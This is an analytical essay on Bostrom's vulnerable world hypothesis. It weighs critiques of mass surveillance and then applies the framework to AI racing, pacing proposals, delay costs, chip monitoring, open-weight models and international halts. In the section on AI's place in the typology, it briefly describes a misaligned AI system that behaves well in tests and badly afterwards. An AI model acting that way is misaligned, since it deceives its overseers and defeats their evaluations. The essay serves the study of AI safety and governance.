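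Bostrom writes that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for a general ability to withstand Type-1 threats. Whether it would be depends on the assumptions, and nobody has good estimates of the probabilities. Weighing the two risks therefore can't settle the matter, but it does show why a large reduction in the risk of devastation is not enough by itself to justify a higher risk of totalitarianism.

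### Harms under honest officials

Surveillance could do damage even if nobody abused it. People often work out new or unpopular ideas in private before they are ready to defend them, and someone who is always on camera may not begin. Bostrom concedes the danger of conformity but thinks that better social control could also create trust that lets new kinds of social and economic life flourish. People have become used to cameras in shops and streets, but it is hard to infer from this whether they would get used to a device that follows them home and still think as freely.

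Mass surveillance could cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is dangerous, and that a test identifies all 8,000 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each dangerous one. Because dangerous people are so rare, nearly everyone the test flags will be innocent, even though it is wrong about very few of the people it examines.

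Bostrom mentions preemptive incarceration as an extreme measure that states might try without universal monitoring. A state might lock people up whenever unreliable indicators suggested a greater than 1 per cent chance that they would attempt to destroy a city. Under the test just described, each flagged person has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the policy would imprison nobody on that evidence alone. Bostrom supposes that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That ratio would require a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, and states would still imprison 800,000 innocent people worldwide.

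Bostrom is predicting what frightened people would accept, and he doesn't endorse it. He also suggests milder versions, in which people under weak suspicion lose access to dangerous equipment or have to wear the freedom tags of his High-tech Panopticon instead of going to prison. The consequences of a false alarm matter a great deal. If a universal system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day and an officer took five minutes to clear each case, about 83,000 officers on eight-hour shifts could handle the 8 million daily alarms, which is feasible. But if the alarms fell at random, about three people in ten would face at least one inquiry a year.

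A system must also catch nearly everyone it is looking for. One that identified 99 per cent of 8,000 dangerous people would miss 80, which could be enough if a single attacker can devastate civilization. Cremer and Kemp doubt that surveillance would work, and say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. American programs watched far less of people's lives than the High-tech Panopticon would, so their record doesn't show that the Panopticon would fail. But anyone who proposes giving up this much privacy should have some evidence that the surveillance would protect people.

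### Making new enemies

Repression could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković names this possibility after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat Ye Wenjie's father to death and the authorities send her to a labor brigade. She comes to despise humanity and later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He fears a vicious circle in which stronger surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so seems to justify more surveillance.

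There is little evidence of how large this effect is, since the main example is fictional. Even in the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire who came to the same cause through radical environmentalism. Bostrom's reasoning about motives also suggests that the effect is limited. If halving the residual would lower Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it would, on the same assumptions, raise the risk by about as much. A surveillance system that stopped most attackers could still be worthwhile even if it created some new ones, but not if those included the officials who ran it.

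Ćirković presents his two alternatives as additions to Bostrom's options. One is deradicalization, together with efforts to limit totalitarian movements. He hopes that people who turned against a totalitarian government began with sound moral instincts and so may be easier to win back. He admits that this would not reduce the residual to zero, but shrinking it would gain time, and many attacks probably need a minimum number of people working together.

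Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what each invention requires. People could then find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom finds giving up technology in general unpromising. Ćirković answers that repairing a car in general also looks hopeless until one asks a mechanic who knows what each part does. To critics who think the map would be too complex, he replies that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible. Auguste Comte, for example, thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Comte's error is a strange defense of a forecasting project, because it was itself a bad forecast. A useful map might also be dangerous to publish, for the same reason that Szilard could not safely explain himself in the easy nukes scenario.

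### Whose security?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to protecting "humanity" as if it were a single thing with a single interest. Governments and empires have often used the word to exclude people or to justify violence against them. In practice, whoever is already powerful will decide what humanity needs and which emergency measures are acceptable. Hobson and Corry fear that securing humanity would become the work of "a global security elite" within existing international hierarchies. They regard Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead.

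They also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat is direct and looming, such as an army at the border, and the emergency ends when the army leaves. A risk is a condition that makes some future harm possible. If governments treat risks like threats, they can always find another condition to control, so the emergency need never end. The vulnerable world hypothesis largely fits this description, since nobody can show that the urn holds no more black balls.

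Ćirković replies that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. If we are unlucky enough, something like the High-tech Panopticon may be necessary. This answers the charge that Bostrom wants maximal surveillance whatever the circumstances, but it leaves open who would measure the threat, and those people might gain power from a high estimate. Bostrom's wording gives some support to the worry about elites. When he limits policing to acts that nearly everyone rejects, he adds in parentheses that a supermajority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should reject them too. He may mean only that a policy needs influential support to be stable, but the powerful would still count for more.

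Cremer and Kemp similarly argue that the organizations most likely to create catastrophic technologies are often the ones that control surveillance: powerful states, their military industries and huge technology firms. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposals and then approve or reject them, and they argue that democracies have a good record of preventing famines and avoiding wars. Public consent would certainly make a surveillance system more legitimate, but it may not make the system much safer in the circumstances that matter most, if Bostrom is right that a majority would vote to jail innocent people after a few cities were destroyed.

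### Doubts about the premises

Some critics doubt that the world is becoming more vulnerable. Hanson wrote in 2018 that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more damage over time with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than one could have 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon came out about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

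The absence of a trend is good evidence against the claim that danger has been growing steadily, but weaker evidence against the possibility that a single discovery could suddenly make the world much more dangerous. In the easy nukes scenario, a data series ending in 1932 would have looked reassuring. Hanson has a more general objection that does not depend on trends, based on the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. He argues that policies designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios tend to turn out badly, and that other extreme scenarios favor less governance. He wants scholars to look for unfamiliar downsides of governance as carefully as Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits.

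One can also question Bostrom's estimate that more than one person in a million would want to cause a catastrophe, which he offers as plausible without deriving it. Most terrorists have political aims that a ruined world would not serve, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake are fewer and probably less competent. For the worst technologies, however, the exact figure hardly matters, because even one in a billion would leave eight people willing to use them.

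A more radical objection is that, although the urn contains black balls, people should draw from it faster. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus, inventing many things at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives in time. But the effect is small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they draw the black ball before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two balls come out together in about 9 per cent of cases, so the chance of drawing the black ball first falls only to about 45 per cent.

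Faster research could help more than this suggests, because it would also shorten the wait for an antidote when the danger comes first. But someone would still have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, while a virus may need only one release. And if a vulnerability has no antidote, faster research would only bring the danger sooner.

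## The four options applied to AI

The 2019 paper is about technology in general and mentions AI only in passing. Which of the four options would help with AI depends on the kind of vulnerability AI creates, and it could create several kinds at once.

### AI's place in the typology

In a note, Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a possible real-world case of a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have incentives to risk devastation. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Suppose launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and another year of work would cut this to 2 per cent, but a less careful rival would use the year to launch first, at a risk of 20 per cent. The leader then does best to launch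 now, although everybody would be safer if both waited. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described this kind of pressure, writing that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

Bostrom also lists AI among the technologies that could make a safe first strike possible. This danger does not depend on superintelligence. He notes that AI, drones and better sensors already threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

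Bostrom does not classify AI's other dangers, but his definitions suggest where they belong. Widely available models that help attackers would point to a Type-1 vulnerability, the type his "easy nukes" example illustrates, but only if they helped a great deal. Teaching a novice to steal passwords would fall far short, while guiding him through making a pandemic virus might be enough. In that case, the black ball would arguably be the virus, which AI would have enabled the novice to make.

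Hidden misalignment suggests a Type-0 vulnerability, an accident that even well-coordinated actors would not avoid. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and a capable one might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. But developers now discuss this danger openly. If one of them had doubts about a system but launched it for fear of a rival, the case would be Type-2a, like that of the physicists who go ahead despite a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere. Misalignment is a Type-0 vulnerability only if careful developers without rivals would also have missed it. An agreement to slow down would relieve the pressure to launch, but a flaw that nobody can detect would still be there when the agreement ended.

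### Pacing instead of pausing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported a limited restriction in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called it reckless to build AI too fast, but thought that not building it would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and controls on the pace of frontier development. The law would let the government block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk.

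Under the speed limit, a company with a significantly stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The plan is an example of what Bostrom calls differential technological development.

Anthropic has taken two smaller steps without waiting for a law. It will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it, and it has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate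 is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its overall progress slows by much less than six weeks.

Waiting periods do more, if companies apply them to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so their figures are not an independent check.

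| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A wait can delay AI development by more than its own length because it recurs with each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is not much longer than the wait, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would gain about four months.

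Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. Even a short waiting period, however, gives evaluators a chance to examine a model before it helps build its successor, though two weeks may be enough time to find a flaw but not to correct it.

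### What delay costs

If advanced AI would save lives, people will die if it is delayed. Bostrom allowed for this in a note to the 2019 paper. He thinks technology probably endangers civilization more than nature does, with one large exception that he calls the "bleeding world hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, the world may be continuously losing a great deal of value until better technology arrives. Someone might believe this because people they love are dying of old age, technology could end suffering that is happening now, or a natural disaster might destroy civilization before it matures. A world could be losing value in this way and also be vulnerable.

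In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how the timing of superintelligence affects people alive today. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, postponing it by six weeks would lead to about 7 million deaths. If Anthropic's six-week delay postpones it by only two or three days, the figure is 340,000 to 510,000. Both estimates are upper limits, since new treatments take time to reach people and some deaths have nothing to do with medicine.

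Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have on average about 40 years left without it. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true when x is below about 97 per cent.

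The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The waiting time that maximizes life expectancy is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the result is negative. With a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the best wait is about eight months. If the risk halves each year, the best wait is about two and a half years. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is more than nine years. In the eight-month example, the launch would go ahead with a remaining risk of nearly 19 per cent, because by then further waiting would cost more in ordinary deaths than it gained in safety.

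Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once people can study the system they are worried about. In his more detailed models, the best policy is therefore often to move quickly until the capability exists, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also wants to slow development before that point, but by Bostrom's reasoning a delay is more useful after training.

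These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delays make extinction less likely. The results also depend on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the simple model's limit would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. People may also reasonably refuse a gamble that raises their life expectancy. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and when he allows for such caution, the best waiting times become somewhat longer. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

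### Training values into AI

Bostrom's second option concerns the motives of people and states. It can also apply to AI systems as they begin to act on their own, which are in some ways easier to change. Developers shape a system's behavior in training, test the result and train it again if they dislike it. A developer who succeeded once could run any number of copies of that system. Nobody can retrain or copy people in this way, including the thousands of strangers who make up the apocalyptic residual.

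It isn't yet clear that developers can succeed even once with a system much more capable than they are. The head of the Alignment Research Center, interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during a period of very rapid progress. People would then depend on research by systems whose values they could not fully check.

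Success would also leave human motives unchanged. A model that does what its users want would help a user who wants to commit mass murder. Its developers must train it to refuse him, and he can then look for a model that hasn't been trained to refuse.

The chance that at least one developer trains an unsafe system rises with the number of developers. Suppose each has a 95 per cent chance of training its system safely, and that their failures are independent. With ten developers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 50 it is 92 per cent. Good intentions don't remove this risk. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people share the same goals but each decides separately whether to take a step. If there are enough of them, somebody will probably underestimate the danger and go ahead.

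Amodei hopes that well-built AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. This is plausible where defenders can act quickly, as when they repair software, but it is less reassuring if one failure is enough to cause disaster. He also tries to change the motives of rival developers through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Bostrom's reasoning gives this approach some support, because a Type-2a race involves few actors. The evidence is Amodei's own account, though, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently thought competition was still the stronger force.

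### Watching chips instead of people

In the easy nukes scenario the ingredients are everywhere, so the police have to watch everyone. Frontier AI is closer to the real atomic bomb because its ingredients are hard to get. Developers need large numbers of specialized chips, housed in data centers that use a lot of electricity, and few organizations can afford them. Authorities could register chip sales, inspect the largest data centers and place evaluators inside the leading companies, without making anyone wear a camera. Lifland favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could probably measure more easily than a model's safety.

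Monitoring how people use models is more intrusive. To catch someone planning an attack, a company has to screen conversations, many of them private. Even so, it would see only what people type into its own service, far less than the High-tech Panopticon would record.

Better algorithms gradually undermine controls on chips. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take 10²⁶/6ᵗ in t years.

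| Years from now | Operations needed | Fraction of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1/36 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1/216 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1/7,776 |

A training run that now occupies 10,000 chips would need about 46 after three years. After five years, a single chip could do it in about a year if it sustained 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the rate of a good data-center chip of the mid-2020s. A law that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would not cover either run.

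The rate may not last, and it may differ between capabilities. The most powerful new systems may still need very large facilities, so inspectors could continue to monitor them, but they could not keep an older capability scarce for long. Chip monitoring might therefore delay the spread of each new dangerous capability for a few years after the first developer reaches it. The delay is valuable if a defense arrives in that time. Otherwise the authorities would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting more computers.

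Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the parameters that training produces. He mainly fears that China could steal a superintelligence while the companies are still developing it. Such a pause would also slow the algorithmic improvements that make chip controls obsolete, but algorithms are ideas, which are much harder to inspect than data centers.

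### Models that anyone can download

Most of this monitoring does not work for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot see how people use these models or take them back after release, much as people cannot return a ball to Bostrom's urn. It therefore has to build in any protection before release.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal canceled only about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, and Moonshot could hardly remove that without making the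 model less useful. Users can also train a downloaded model on the missing material.

So far, the consequences look more like an increase in ordinary crime than a Type-1 vulnerability. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and the agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Some attackers used cheap open models and others bought illicitly resold access to models, so a ban on open weights would not have stopped them all.

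This is more reassuring about cyberattacks, for which defenses already exist, than about biology, where a model might help someone make a pathogen that has no vaccine. Falling costs also bring any kind of attack closer to the Type-1 threshold.

### International agreements and the case for a halt

Effective global governance, as Bostrom describes it, would include the capacity to regulate development races and the deployment of possible black balls. Nothing that governments agreed or proposed in November 2026 came close to creating that capacity.

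On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. In the following two weeks, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight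 within a year*. An agreement without the United States and China would leave the main participants in the AI race free to continue it.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for much stronger measures in their 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want states to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later to use it for an internationally coordinated halt. They think the three alternatives they consider all carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe: a US national project to win the race and control AI worldwide, the present light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The US project resembles the dominant superpower that Bostrom thought could in theory stabilize the world. The Off Switch follows his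 advice to build the capacity before an emergency.

Lifland reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a purely domestic slowdown cannot last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as competition allowed.

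Opponents ask who would control the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Axios's *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford audits whose cost might ruin a small competitor. Amodei's plan would give the government the final decision, which partly answers Karpf. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with that power too, but thinks it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

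Bostrom has become more explicit about how a pause could backfire. Work could continue in secret or move to less cooperative states. A ban with an exemption for national security could push AI development into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater danger of coups. A strictly enforced international prohibition might become permanent, and the apparatus enforcing it might lead towards global totalitarianism. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to slow down and use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any lead is only a few months. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two sides might suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers were idle.

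None of this withdraws the 2019 argument, which gave a reason for stronger global governance but no overall verdict on it. It does show that the surveillance needed to enforce a halt depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. For a few months, inspectors in a small number of data centers might be enough. If the halt lasted many years and algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips and eventually, perhaps, personal computers. Enforcing the agreement could then require mass surveillance, even if the agreement began as a narrow alternative to it.
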